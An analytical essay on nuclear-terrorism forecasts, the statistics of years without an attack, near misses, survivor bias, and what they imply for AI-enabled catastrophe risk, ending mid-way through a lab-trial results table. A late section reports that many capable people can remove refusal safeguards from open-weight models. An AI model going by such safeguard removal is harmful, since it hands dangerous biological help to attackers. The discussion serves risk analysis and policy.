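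The American drop is less alarming than it looks, at least for theft. NTI attributes most of it to the weakened independence of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, after White House orders to reorganise the agency and the loss of about a tenth of its staff. The Commission licenses civilian nuclear sites, while the Energy and Defense Departments look after nearly all of the country's weapons material. An independent regulator is valuable, but losing one does not directly expose that material to theft. NTI also notes that the United States, like Russia, has suspended international cooperation, which affects stores abroad that American money and advice once helped to secure.

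NTI's *Restore forward progress on nuclear security*, part of the previous edition, reported that the median score of countries with weapons-usable material had already fallen, for the first time since the index began. The number of countries with such material has barely changed in ten years, but eight of them had enlarged their stocks in three years, including France, Britain, India and Pakistan. According to SBS, Russia has made about 4,000 kilograms more since 2023, enough for over 300 weapons. NTI attributes much of the growth elsewhere to plants that separate plutonium from used reactor fuel.

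Pakistan's arsenal has grown since Bunn called it small and heavily guarded. He worried about insiders. In at least two cases, serving officers working with al-Qaeda had come close to assassinating President Musharraf, and Bunn asked how far the officers guarding the weapons could be trusted. Since his assessment, Pakistan has developed short-range nuclear missiles for use near the Indian border. Allison fears that a rogue commander or a terrorist group could more easily steal a small weapon from the front than a large one from a depot.

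Guarding nuclear material does not stop a government that wants to sell it. North Korea helped Syria build a reactor for making plutonium, which Israel destroyed in 2007. President Bush had warned North Korea in 2006 that he would hold it fully accountable for any such transfer, but in October 2008 he took it off the list of state sponsors of terrorism. Allison concludes that North Korea might sell material to anyone. The sale shows that it would take great risks for money, but the buyer was another government, one that other countries could retaliate against and that had its own reasons to keep the deal secret.

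Iran's uranium is the newest concern. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement, which Allison had counted among the things that lowered the risk, Iran gave up 98 percent of its enriched uranium. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and by mid-2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to as much as 60 percent. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites. Investing News Network's *US Faces Dilemma Over Iran’s Buried Enriched Uranium* reported that the material was believed to lie in damaged tunnels at Isfahan and Natanz. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said everything was under the rubble and Iran had no plan to recover it, but that the IAEA would supervise any recovery. President Trump said the United States was "not focused on that" but might be at some point.

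The two countries attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S. War on Iran* (2026), published ten days into the strikes, predicted that Iran would still have its expertise, and probably key materials for a bomb, after the war.

A terrorist group would find this uranium hard to steal and use. It is below weapons grade, so a crude device would need more than the usual 50 kilograms, and Iran kept it as a chemical compound that a bomb-maker would first have to turn into metal. The collapsed tunnels are also a good barrier against a small team with a truck. The risk would grow if Iran dug the uranium out and moved it in secret, or if the government lost control of the people who know where it is.

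Investing News Network treats Niger as a parallel to Iran. Niger's military government holds about 1,000 tonnes of uranium, taken from a French-run mine, at a base in the capital that Islamic State militants attacked early in 2026. Iran's enriched stock weighs less than a two-thousandth as much but would be far more dangerous if terrorists obtained it. Niger's uranium is unenriched, and a group that stole all of it would be no closer to a bomb without an enrichment plant.

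IAEA inspectors tracked Iran's stock of enriched uranium closely until the bombing of June 2025 but could not check it in the months that followed. If some of the containers had gone missing from the tunnels, no one outside Iran would have been able to notice.

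## What the years without an attack can show statistically

The case histories and theft records leave open how much the years without an attack should count against the forecasters. In 2018 Allison compared each decade to the toss of a coin that lands heads, meaning an attack, 51 percent of the time. We learn very little from a single tails, and two in a row, he wrote, have a chance of one in four (0.49 × 0.49 is 24 percent). Showing statistically that he had been wrong would take "a lifetime of successive decades". Only one decade had passed when he wrote this. By his own reckoning the second ended with 2024, also without an attack.

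By the usual standard of statistical testing he was right. Statisticians conventionally reject a hypothesis when it gives what happened a chance of less than 5 percent. Four tails in a row have a 5.8 percent chance on Allison's coin and five have 2.8 percent, so five quiet decades would be needed, to the end of 2054. Counting in years brings the date forward a little. If p is the yearly probability, the number of quiet years needed to reject it is

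ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), rounded up.

The statistics paper *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) uses the same formula to determine when a run of failures is long enough to treat a probability as practically zero. The formula gives 42 years without an attack for Allison's 6.9 percent a year, 87 for Bunn's 3.4 percent, 14 for Garwin's 20 percent, and 29 for the 10 percent Garwin also mentioned. The 14 years for Garwin's higher figure had passed by 2021.

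Albright's forecast of under 1 percent in ten years would need nearly 3,000 years without an attack before this test rejected it. That is reasonable, since Albright expected quiet years, but it shows the weakness of Allison's defence of his own forecast. The test determines only whether a single forecast is bad enough to reject. Allison correctly observed that the evidence did not require him to abandon his estimate, then wrote that he therefore stood behind it. That does not follow, because many other estimates passed the same test, including some that were a fiftieth of his.

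He compared the problem in a footnote to judging a star investor, and asked how many good years it would take to conclude that the investor had a 60 percent chance of picking the right stock. It would take about 150 picks, on average, for the results to favour skill over guessing by twenty to one, because 60 percent is so close to the 50 percent of someone who picks at random. Allison's and Albright's estimates were much further apart. A decade without an attack has a 99 percent chance on Albright's figure and a 49 percent chance on Allison's, so it is twice as probable if Albright was right, and two such decades are four times as probable. Statisticians call the ratio of the two probabilities a Bayes factor.

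### Setting the forecasts against each other

Bayes' theorem turns these ratios into degrees of belief. Suppose someone had no idea in 2004 which of four forecasters to trust and gave each a 25 percent chance of being right. After twenty years without an attack, she multiplies each 25 percent by the probability of those years under that forecast, then rescales the results to add up to 100 percent. The table takes Albright's "under 1 percent" as exactly 1 percent and assumes that each risk was constant from year to year.

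| Forecast | Yearly probability | Chance of no attack in 20 years | Belief before | Belief after | Chance of an attack in the next 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garwin | 20% | 1% | 25% | 1% | 89% |
| Allison | 6.9% | 24% | 25% | 14% | 51% |
| Bunn | 3.4% | 50% | 25% | 29% | 29% |
| Albright | 0.1% | 98% | 25% | 57% | 1% |

The four chances of twenty years without an attack add up to 1.73, so her belief in Allison's forecast is now 0.24 / 1.73, or 14 percent, a drop of almost half. Her belief in Garwin's forecast has fallen nearly to zero, and her belief in Albright's has more than doubled. To get an overall chance of an attack in the next decade, she weights each figure in the last column by her belief in that forecast and adds the results. The total has fallen from 43 percent at the start to 17 percent after the twenty years without an attack.

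Bunn's forecast contributes 8.5 percentage points of the 17 percent, and Allison's contributes 7. Albright's, which she now thinks is the most likely to be right, adds only about half a point. So a person can believe that the lowest forecast is probably right and still reasonably put the chance of an attack far above it, as long as she thinks the higher ones might be right. This is a better reason to keep worrying than the coin argument, and it doesn't require anyone to defend the 51 percent figure.

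The coin argument wrongly treats the coin's weighting as known. Two tails would be no reason to doubt a weighting known to be 51 percent, but the accuracy of Allison's figure was in dispute. When he wrote in late 2017, thirteen years had passed without an attack. Someone who had at first trusted the four forecasters equally would by then have cut her forecast for the following decade from 43 to about 22 percent. Allison kept his at 51 percent or higher. He could justify that by pointing to new dangers, as he did, or by having been very sure of the original number, but the statistics did not support him in the way he suggested.

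The quiet years also support Allison's critics less strongly than they might like. The result depends on the starting beliefs, and giving each forecaster equal weight is only a convenient choice. Someone who in 2004 thought Allison ten times as likely to be right as Albright should still favour him by about two and a half to one after twenty quiet years. The result also depends on which forecasters are included. If Mueller is added, with odds so low that the risk is effectively zero, and each of the five starts with 20 percent, the final forecast is 11 percent instead of 17. The record is little help in choosing between Mueller and Albright. Twenty quiet years were practically certain on Mueller's odds and 98 percent likely on Albright's, and even another century without an attack would give little reason to prefer one over the other.

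An attack would have been far more informative than its absence. At least one explosion in the twenty years would have been 38 times as probable on Allison's figure as on Albright's, while no explosion was only four times as probable on Albright's figure as on Allison's. Allison's forecast was close to even, and such a forecast gains much support if the event occurs and loses little if it does not.

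The calculation starts in 2004 because the forecasters already knew what had happened before then. They had presumably taken the lack of attacks in the 1990s into account when they chose their numbers, so counting those years again would penalise them twice.

### If the risk did not stay the same

The reasoning so far assumes a constant yearly probability, which is unrealistic, since al-Qaeda in 2001 was a different organisation from al-Qaeda in 2021. The cryptographer Martin Hellman makes the same assumption about nuclear war between states in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, although he thinks the risk has varied. He estimates that the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962 probably accounted for more than 10 percent of all the risk in sixty-six years, but only 0.13 percent of the time. He uses an average because he has little idea when the next dangerous month will come.

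The assumption matters less for the past than for the future. The chance of going twenty years without an attack is the product of the chances for each year, so a run of years without one limits how high the total risk could plausibly have been but doesn't show when it was highest. Garwin at one point limited his estimate to "the next year". If his 20 percent held for five years and the annual risk then dropped to 1 percent, the chance of no attack in twenty years was about 28 percent, compared with about 1 percent if the risk had stayed at 20 percent. Twenty years without an attack would then be only weak evidence against his estimate.

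Two hypothetical histories fit the twenty years without an attack about equally well. In one, the yearly risk starts at Allison's 6.9 percent and falls by a tenth each year as governments lock up uranium and hunt down terrorist leaders. The chance of no attack over the twenty years is 54 percent, and the chance of an attack in the following decade is about 5 percent. In the other, the risk starts at 1 percent and rises by a tenth each year as knowledge spreads and cooperation breaks down. The chance of no attack over the twenty years is 56 percent, but the chance of an attack in the following decade is about 68 percent.

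Statistical methods cannot distinguish between these histories using only the absence of attacks. Allison's 2018 claim that the world was "running faster" but "falling further behind" implies that the second is closer to the truth. Supporting that claim would require other evidence, such as more groups trying to get a bomb or more stolen material on the market, and the public records show neither. The 17 percent figure is therefore best read as an estimate for a future that resembles the past two decades. Anyone with good reason to think conditions are getting worse should use a higher one.

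### Upper limits, and which years to count

The record can also help estimate how high the risk could have been, without relying on any forecasts. The simplest estimate of a yearly probability is the number of events divided by the number of years. With no events, this estimate is zero whether the period is two years or two hundred, so it doesn't help anyone decide on precautions. Doctors face the same problem when a new treatment has not yet harmed a patient. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces the modern discussion to a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who stressed that seeing no events does not justify concluding that there is no risk. Other statisticians have advised doctors to report an upper limit on the risk of complications that have not yet happened.

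The upper limit is the yearly probability of an attack that would leave only a 5 percent chance of n years without one. It equals 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n when n is large. The 22 years without an attack from 2004 to 2026 give a limit of about 13 percent a year, assuming the risk was the same every year.

The 13 percent limit is an upper bound, so the true risk could be much lower. The physicist Adrian Kent made this point about a different danger in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*. Before the RHIC particle collider began work in New York State, other physicists had used the absence of certain natural disasters to show that the chance of its destroying the Earth was below two in a hundred million over ten years. Kent objected that such arguments give bounds on a risk, not estimates of it. They were consistent with a true risk of zero, and a bound was only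 as reliable as the assumptions behind it. The limit for nuclear terrorism is also consistent with zero. It rules out Garwin's forecast of 20 percent, if he meant it to last, but none of the others.

To get a single best estimate, people sometimes add half an event to the count and one year to the total. With no attacks in 22 years, this gives 0.5 / 23, or 2.2 percent a year, close to the 2 percent that follows from Lewis's objection to Garwin. The agreement means little, because the half event is a convention for avoiding zero and the result changes a good deal with the starting year.

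Choosing that year is the hardest part. A year counts as exposure only if an attack could have happened in it, and including years when one could not makes the record look more reassuring than it is. The table shows how the limit depends on the year chosen.

| Years counted | Quiet years | Upper limit on the yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| From 1945, when the first atomic bombs exploded | 81 | 3.6% |
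| From 1988, when Aum and al-Qaeda were taking shape | 38 | 7.6% |
| From 1991, when the Soviet Union broke up | 35 | 8.2% |
| From 2001, the year of the September attacks | 25 | 11.3% |
| From 2004, when Allison published his forecast | 22 | 12.7% |
| 1993 to 2003, when groups are known to have been seeking a bomb | 11 | 23.8% |

Counting from 1945 gives the strongest result, which excludes Allison's 6.9 percent and almost excludes Bunn's 3.4. But in 1945 only one government had the bomb, very little weapons-usable uranium or plutonium existed, and no terrorist group is known to have wanted a bomb. Hellman faces a similar choice for nuclear war and starts in 1955. He remarks that a slightly earlier or later date would not change his argument. That is true for nuclear war, because two states had the weapons and the motive continuously from then on, but the result for terrorism depends heavily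 on the starting date.

It would also be wrong simply to drop the years before 1988. If, as Bunn thought, no capable group wanted a bomb in that period, those years are evidence of how often such a group appears, though not of how likely it is to succeed. The right period depends on the question. For the risk while a group like al-Qaeda is trying, only the years from about 1993 to 2003 count, and the lack of an attack in those years rules out almost no estimate. For the risk in a year about which nothing else is known, a longer period is fair, because most years have had no such group. Allison's forecast was about a world in which al-Qaeda was at its most ambitious, so the shorter periods are a fairer test of it.

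Attempts are arguably a better unit of exposure than years. Before its fatal crash in July 2000, the supersonic Concorde had the best safety record of any airliner, with no deaths. That one accident made it statistically the most dangerous because it had made so few flights, according to a Washington Post article that Hellman quotes. In eight decades, the case histories of nuclear terrorism contain only three attempts to get a bomb on a strict count, or seven on a loose one, and none led to an explosion. By the same method, the upper limit on the chance that an attempt succeeds is 63 percent with three attempts and 35 percent with seven. Rejecting Bunn's figure of 5.6 percent would take 52 failed attempts.

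### What it would mean to have been lucky

For judging a forecast, the world was lucky if the risk was high and years without an attack were therefore improbable. Luck in this sense is a matter of degree. If Garwin was right about a steady 20 percent annual risk, the chance of twenty years without an attack was one in 87, and the world was very lucky. The chance was about one in four if Allison was right, and one in two if Bunn was right. If Albright was right, hardly any luck was involved.

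Twenty years without an attack therefore cannot show by themselves whether luck was at work, because they could have happened whether the danger was high or low. They can still change how plausible luck is. Someone who began by trusting the four forecasters equally would have given Garwin and Allison, whose figures made twenty years without an attack less likely than not, a combined 50 percent chance of being right. After those twenty years, she would give them about 15 percent. The better the outcome, the more evidence it takes to show that it was luck, and whoever claims that the danger was high all along has to provide that evidence.

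Historians of nuclear weapons have argued about the role of luck in relation to states' arsenals. In *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility*, Benoît Pelopidas complains that scholars have left luck out of their accounts, although political and military leaders have long acknowledged that it helped to prevent nuclear disaster. He thinks a bias towards survival in the scholarship makes it hard for researchers to take seriously the catastrophes that did not happen. In an earlier article, *The unbearable lightness of luck*, he reviews research on the limits of predicting and controlling nuclear crises. He argues that overconfidence in people's ability to control the weapons is itself a danger, and that some of its sources are especially acute in France.

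His concern with control points to a second sense of the word, in which people call an outcome lucky when it did not depend on anything they did. When al-Qaeda negotiated over a cylinder of supposed uranium in Sudan, no government was in a position to stop the deal, so in this sense the world was lucky that the group came away with nothing usable. But if most people who offered uranium for sale were swindlers, as the record of the black market suggests, the deal was likely to fail anyway, and in the sense of probability there was not much luck involved.

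Probability matters to forecasters, but governments should also care whether they control the risk. A danger that stays small only because criminals cheat terrorists is still small, but it could grow without any government noticing, since no government was keeping it down. Pelopidas's warning applies even if the overall risk was always low. An official who sees twenty years without an attack and credits the guards may be taking comfort from something the guards had nothing to do with.

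### What near misses can add

Because there are so few disasters to study, Hellman looks at how close each year came to one. He treats each year of nuclear deterrence as a coin toss in which heads means nuclear war. Sixty-six tails in a row are weak evidence about the chance of heads. But if the coin sometimes teetered on its edge before falling, that suggests heads was more likely than the results alone indicate, and if it always fell flat at once, that suggests heads was less likely.

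Concorde shows how analysts could estimate the risk of a disaster that has not yet happened. The 2000 crash had four steps: a tyre burst after hitting debris on the runway, the burst tyre broke open a fuel tank, the leaking fuel caught fire, and the fire brought the plane down. No Concorde had reached the last step before then, but its tyres had failed between ten and a hundred times as often as those of ordinary airliners, and more than one failure in ten had pierced a tank. An analyst who multiplied those rates by the chance of a fire and the chance that a fire would be fatal, both of which could have been estimated from other aircraft, would have seen the danger before anyone died.

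The same reasoning gives a tougher test of Bunn's model when applied to groups that obtain a bomb or its material, instead of to explosions. In his example, such a group has a 28 percent chance of exploding a bomb, so for every explosion, two or three other groups should have had the material and failed later. His rate of 0.6 attempts a year implies about twelve attempts in the twenty years after he published, each with a one in five chance of obtaining a bomb or the material for one. The chance that all twelve would fail to obtain either is about 7 percent, compared with a 50 percent chance of no explosion. As far as anyone knows, no group obtained either in that time.

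The known record may be incomplete, because a group that obtained uranium and then gave up or botched the work might leave no public trace. If half of such cases stayed secret, the chance of a record as clean as the known one would rise from 7 to about 19 percent. Even so, the absence of known thefts is stronger evidence against Bunn's inputs than the absence of explosions. Bunn could reply that he overestimated the number of attempts, not the odds that each would succeed.

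This test counts less against Allison's estimate, because he thought the later steps were easy. If a group with material had a 90 percent chance of building a bomb and a 90 percent chance of delivering it, most thefts would end in an explosion, and there would be few near misses to find. On his yearly figure, the chance of twenty years without a successful theft would be about 17 percent, not far below the 24 percent chance of no explosion. With Bunn's odds for the later steps and Allison's overall figure, about five groups should have obtained material in that time, and the chance that none did is under 1 percent. No group is known to have reached the stage of building a bomb, so if the world was lucky, the luck must have been that no group got the material. The question is then how hard the material was to steal or buy.

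A few events might look like near misses, but on the public record none went beyond the first part of a path to an attack, in Hellman's terms. The armed men who broke into Pelindaba in 2007 do not seem to have gone for the uranium. Smirnov, the engineer who took uranium home from Podolsk, was caught by luck, and his case shows that theft was possible. But he had too little for a bomb and no known buyer.

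The most frightening episode, the false report in October 2001 of a stolen bomb in New York, was not a near miss, because it involved no actual progress toward an explosion. The National Academies note that Bayesian reasoning can account for false alarms and missed warnings as well as real ones. Suppose, for illustration, that before the report the chance of a bomb in New York was one in 10,000, and that an agent would be twenty times as likely to send such a report if there was a bomb as if there was not. The report raises the chance to about one in 500, which is high enough to justify a search and to send the vice president out of Washington, though a bomb is still very unlikely. Once the CIA knew that the report was mistaken, the chance returned to one in 10,000.

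False alarms matter more in a confrontation between states, because a government that mistakes something on radar for incoming missiles might fire its own, whereas a mistaken report of a terrorist bomb sets off a search. The New York scare showed how little officials knew about al-Qaeda's abilities, which explains why many of them remained afraid for years, so it is evidence about the sources of the forecasts more than about the risk of an attack.

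Experience with states also shows how hard it is to estimate how likely a near miss was to end in disaster. According to Scouras, President Kennedy said after the Cuban missile crisis that the chance of the Soviet Union's going to war had seemed to him "somewhere between one out of three and even". Twenty-six years later, his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, thought the chance of nuclear war had been at most one in 100. Both had sat in the same meetings, and neither had known that a Soviet submarine captain had reportedly ordered his crew to ready a nuclear torpedo before another officer talked him out of it, which became public only in 2002. Hellman thinks a figure of around 25 percent for the torpedo's use would be reasonable, because one of the two officers involved wanted to fire it. This method is rough, but it is hard to suggest a better one.

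The political scientist Andrew Bennett, in the same volume as Scouras and Hellman, writes that people involved in close calls have an incentive to underreport them and occasionally to exaggerate them. Both incentives are strong in the case of nuclear terrorism. The director of a laboratory that has lost uranium would rather not say so, while an official seeking money for border detectors, or a government at war with the group in question, has reason to exaggerate how advanced a plot was. Terrorists also boast, as bin Laden did in November 2001. The story of the submarine took forty years to come out, so the public may not yet know everything that happened in 2007 or 2015. The absence of known serious near misses lowers the probability that the world was lucky, but by less than it would if such cases always came to light.

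### Why survivor bias is weak here

A more philosophical objection applies to any argument from past safety. If a certain disaster would kill everyone, nobody could look back on it, so everyone who asks how often it happens will find that it never has, whether the risk is one in a billion or one in two. Tegmark and Bostrom's *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005) used this point against people who took the Earth's long survival as proof that planet-destroying events are rare. It avoided the problem by using the ages of other planets and the Earth's rather late formation to estimate that such events happen at most about once in a billion years. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) applied the idea to asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars. Historical records will systematically understate the frequency of events that would have prevented anyone from being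 here to read them.

Some writers extend the idea to nuclear war. *Nuclear Fine-Tuning*, an essay by a philosophy student, applies it to the decades since the first atomic test in 1945 and argues that it holds for any past danger that would have greatly reduced the world's population. Another online essay, *We've been fine before so we'll be fine again is a fallacy*, adds that the error grows with the severity of the crisis.

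A terrorist bomb would kill too few people for the deaths to bias what survivors observe by much. Allison estimated that one near Times Square would kill half a million people, about one in 16,000 of those now alive. Suppose his forecast was right, so that 24 in every 100 possible twenty-year histories have no attack. If an attack killed everyone, all surviving observers would live in histories without one, and they could infer nothing about the risk from that. If it killed half of humanity, about 39 percent of surviving observers would live in histories without an attack, rather than 24 percent. If it destroyed part of one city, the figure would stay within a hundredth of a percentage point of 24 percent. Almost everyone would survive to learn of such an attack, so the absence of one is evidence against the forecast.

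The bias is strong, however, for a person who lives and works in midtown Manhattan, and Kristof described it accurately when he joked that he could not lose his bet. A terrorist bomb might also start a war, for instance if a government blamed a rival state. But even if one terrorist explosion in ten led to a war that killed half of humanity, the 24 percent would rise only to about 25.

Philosophers also dispute whether the bias exists even for the end of the world. Thomas, in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that it is essentially irrelevant to estimating risks. On standard accounts of evidence, what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, and Thomas thinks it does not matter in itself that they could not easily have had different evidence. This dispute does not affect the case of nuclear terrorism, because an attack would have left billions of people alive to observe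 it.

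## What the case teaches about the absence of an AI-enabled catastrophe

As far as anyone knows, nobody has used an AI system to cause mass deaths, and no AI system has caused them by acting without permission. People who warn of such a catastrophe are in much the same position as Allison in 2004, because the event they describe has never happened and their critics can cite each year without it as an argument against them.

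Comparisons with nuclear weapons entered the debate about AI early. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), leading scientists signed a letter that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed an agency for AI modelled on the IAEA. Those comparisons were with the weapons of states, but the forecasts of nuclear terrorism more closely match one fear about AI, that it will let a small group or a single person kill on a scale that only governments could manage before.

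### Opposite conclusions from the same record

Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026) make the fullest sceptical use of the record in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*. They recall that the fear of terrorists with weapons of mass destruction helped to justify the invasion of Iraq, and they think a more sober view of what terrorists could do might have made leaders more cautious. They also cite President Obama's 2009 warning that terror could come from "a few key strokes on the computer". They know of no destructive cyber-attack that anyone can confidently attribute to a terrorist organisation, and in the meantime terrorists killed people with knives and vehicles. They argue that money and attention given to imagined AI attacks are not available for real ones, and that a fear can come to seem plausible just because people keep repeating it.

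The cyber example supports the sceptics less than it seems to, because Glazzard and colleagues themselves think that cyber-attacks by hostile states and criminal gangs are potentially a far greater risk than terrorism with generative AI. The old warnings were wrong more about who would attack than about the technology, so a lack of AI-enabled terrorism is weak evidence about what a state or a gang might do.

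Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) puts fear of AI at the end of a long list of popular predictions that industrial technology would destroy civilisation, after nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming. Survivor bias makes such a list useless for judging predictions of human extinction, because nobody would be alive to compile it if one had come true. That bias hardly affects the record of AI-assisted attacks that kill thousands or even millions, so the years without such an attack do count as evidence about that kind of catastrophe.

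*Catastrophic AI misuse*, published by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, partly credits international norms for the absence of nuclear strikes since Nagasaki. The organisation fears that AI will lead to new weapons faster than institutions can respond. Norms may restrain states, but Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda ignored them and failed to build nuclear weapons because they could not get the material. For terrorism, the case for worry therefore depends on whether AI removes practical obstacles.

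Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* (2026) quotes an essay in which Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, imagines large numbers of malicious but otherwise average people with an easy way to kill millions, and concludes that "sooner or later one of them will do it". Like Buffett's warning of 2002, this prediction has no end date, so no number of years without an attack could refute it. But it depends on the method being easy, and researchers can test that.

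Terrorism researchers Broekaert and Clarke expect that neither the talk of pandemonium nor the naive view of AI as a force only for good will hold up. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, published in July 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the expected effect as "cumulative rather than revolutionary", as extremists adopt whatever AI tools come with ordinary software.

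### A short record of a changing technology

Any starting date for the AI record is arbitrary, but OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in March 2023 is a reasonable one, and three full years have passed since then. By the method applied earlier to nuclear terrorism, three years without an event give an upper limit of about 63 percent a year, compared with about 13 percent for the nuclear record since 2004. Hardly anyone has put the yearly risk from AI near 63 percent, so the three years rule out almost no one's estimate. Even if the risk had been 20 percent a year, the figure Garwin gave for nuclear terrorism, there would have been a 51 percent chance of three years without a catastrophe.

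The limit is even looser for the models that worry people most. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Counting from mid-2025 gives about a year and a half without a catastrophe, which puts the upper limit at 86 percent a year.

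A terrorist group needed the same kind of uranium for a bomb in 2024 as in 2004, so the years in between are evidence about roughly the same problem. AI models, however, improve every few months. The absence of a catastrophe in 2023 is therefore weak evidence about the risk from 2026 models, much as the absence of nuclear terrorism in 1945, when hardly any bomb material existed, is weak evidence about the risk in later decades.

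We can learn little from a short record when the risk is changing. Suppose the yearly risk of an AI-enabled catastrophe started at 1 percent and doubled every year. There would be a 93 percent chance of three years without a catastrophe, followed by a 47 percent chance of at least one in the next three. If the risk stayed at 1 percent, those chances would be 97 percent and 3 percent. Observers in the third year could not tell which case they were in. A sceptic may fairly answer that nobody has shown that the risk is doubling, and that defences can improve too.

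Allison predicted an event clear enough to bet on, but with AI it is harder to say which event has not happened. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, argue that many catastrophic risks from advanced AI are unanticipated as well as unobserved, so analysts cannot list the events to which they would assign probabilities. If they are right, a model like Bunn's, which multiplies the probabilities of known steps, will miss any risk that nobody thought of. This vagueness also makes broad claims of danger easy to defend, because a forecaster who never specified an event can't be wrong about it.

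The Belfer Center, where Allison's charts came from, published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* by Stephen Casper and three co-authors on 15 October 2026. The paper ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major cyber, biological or chemical attack with AI may occur, which is more than most nuclear forecasters offered. But these predictions can be checked only after such an attack, so a long period without one would not count against them.

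### How many people have tried

The nuclear case histories contain only two sustained efforts to get a bomb, and the lack of attempts probably explains much of the absence of nuclear terrorism. Biological attacks are rare too. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen in history. That makes it hard to know whether lack of knowledge or something else stops people.

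The best argument that something other than a lack of knowledge limits biological attacks is that many people already have the knowledge. The United States awards nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in the biological and biomedical sciences, yet the anthrax letters of 2001 remain its deadliest biological attack of modern times. Batalis concludes that people with the skills for such an attack do not necessarily want to carry one out. Sceptics about nuclear terrorism made the same argument about the world's physicists.

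The lack of attacks so far is still compatible with a serious risk, however. Suppose that 200,000 people have earned such a degree since 2001 and that none of them has used it for a deadly attack. The 3/n rule then gives an upper limit of about one in 67,000 on the chance that any one of them would. If AI gave an equivalent ability to ten million people, that limit would allow for up to 150 attackers, though the record would also be consistent with none. Long training under supervision may screen out some of the people who would do harm, and AI could let them skip it. But a doctorate also comes with access to a laboratory, which a chatbot can't provide.

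Developers of closed models, which run only on the developer's computers, can look for attempts directly. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases, disclosed by Anthropic in September 2026, in which the company blocked chats where scientists were using its chatbot Claude for worrying biological research. Nobody had comparable information about who was trying to buy uranium in 1998. The cases don't establish what the scientists wanted, since research that could help an attacker can also help a vaccine designer. But they do suggest that attempts can be counted, and that people with training will make a good share of them.

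Nobody can keep such a count for open-weight models, because anyone can download their trained parameters and run them privately. A person who asked one for help with a weapon, failed and gave up would leave as little trace as a group that looked for uranium and found none. As in the nuclear case, these hidden failures would support the sceptics if anyone could count them.

People with violent plans already use AI. *Guardrails Under Test*, published in July 2026 by the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism, reports more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI served as an operational assistant. The organisation links them to more than 70 deaths, but AI did not necessarily cause those deaths, since many of the attackers might have managed without it. The cases are also not evidence that violent people are seeking weapons of mass destruction.

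### Uranium can be locked up, but released models cannot

Allison's plan depended on guarding or removing a scarce material. Ukraine gave up its uranium after holding it for two decades, and the removal still reduced the danger. A similar plan would not work for a model whose weights have been published, because anyone can copy them and the developer cannot recall them, even two days after release. A file also isn't used up the way a bomb's uranium is, so any number of people can use it at once.

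Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but determined tampering defeats those safeguards. Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at RAND, says in *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that the open-weight models her team tested were quite comparable to the most advanced ones, and that many capable people could remove the safeguards. Earlier in the year, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put open models about a year behind closed ones. The gap seems to depend on the task. In a test by British and American government institutes, Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step simulated cyber-attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American systems.

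A lag between closed and open models gives defenders time to see what closed models can do and prepare before open models can do it. But if open models keep improving, a capability that is dangerous in a closed model this year may be available without safeguards the next.

Developers can test an open-weight model before they release it, but they cannot take it back afterward. OpenAI reported in *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (August 2025) that it had trained its open-weight model, gpt-oss, to be as capable as possible in biology and cyber-attack. The result still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of biological risk. The test was a good precaution, but like a survey of a uranium store's fences, it assessed one moment, and someone may later find a more effective way to misuse the model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found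 no commonly adopted standard for deciding when or how developers should release advanced models openly.

Guerra, however, describes getting information from a model as a small step in a long process. An attacker would then have to obtain materials, build and test a biological agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. Mueller made the same kind of argument about a nuclear bomb. It is a good argument, because a text file cannot replace a laboratory, just as a published bomb design could not replace uranium.

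The physical obstacles to making a biological weapon are nevertheless easier to overcome than a lack of highly enriched uranium. Dangerous microbes, unlike highly enriched uranium, exist in nature and reproduce. Private companies also make DNA to order for legitimate research, so much of the guarding that governments do for uranium falls to them. They can check orders against lists of dangerous sequences. In February 2026, no American rule required these checks, according to Transformer. By late November, the United States had imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, and biosecurity experts gave them tempered praise, according to a *Science* report cited by Homeland Security News Wire.

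Allison's strategy therefore applies to biological materials, which governments can still lock up, but it fails for released software. Most of the specialised programs that biologists use to design proteins are already open to all. RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research group, found no correlation between a program's potential for misuse and whether its makers had published it openly. These programs require expertise, so for now they mostly help people who could already do serious harm.

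### What the laboratory trial found

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the best test of whether AI helps untrained people do laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a real laboratory. The tasks used harmless material but together resembled the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Nobody taught either group any techniques, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

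| | With AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate the researchers planned for, core sequence | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters, core sequence | 27.0% | 12.0% |
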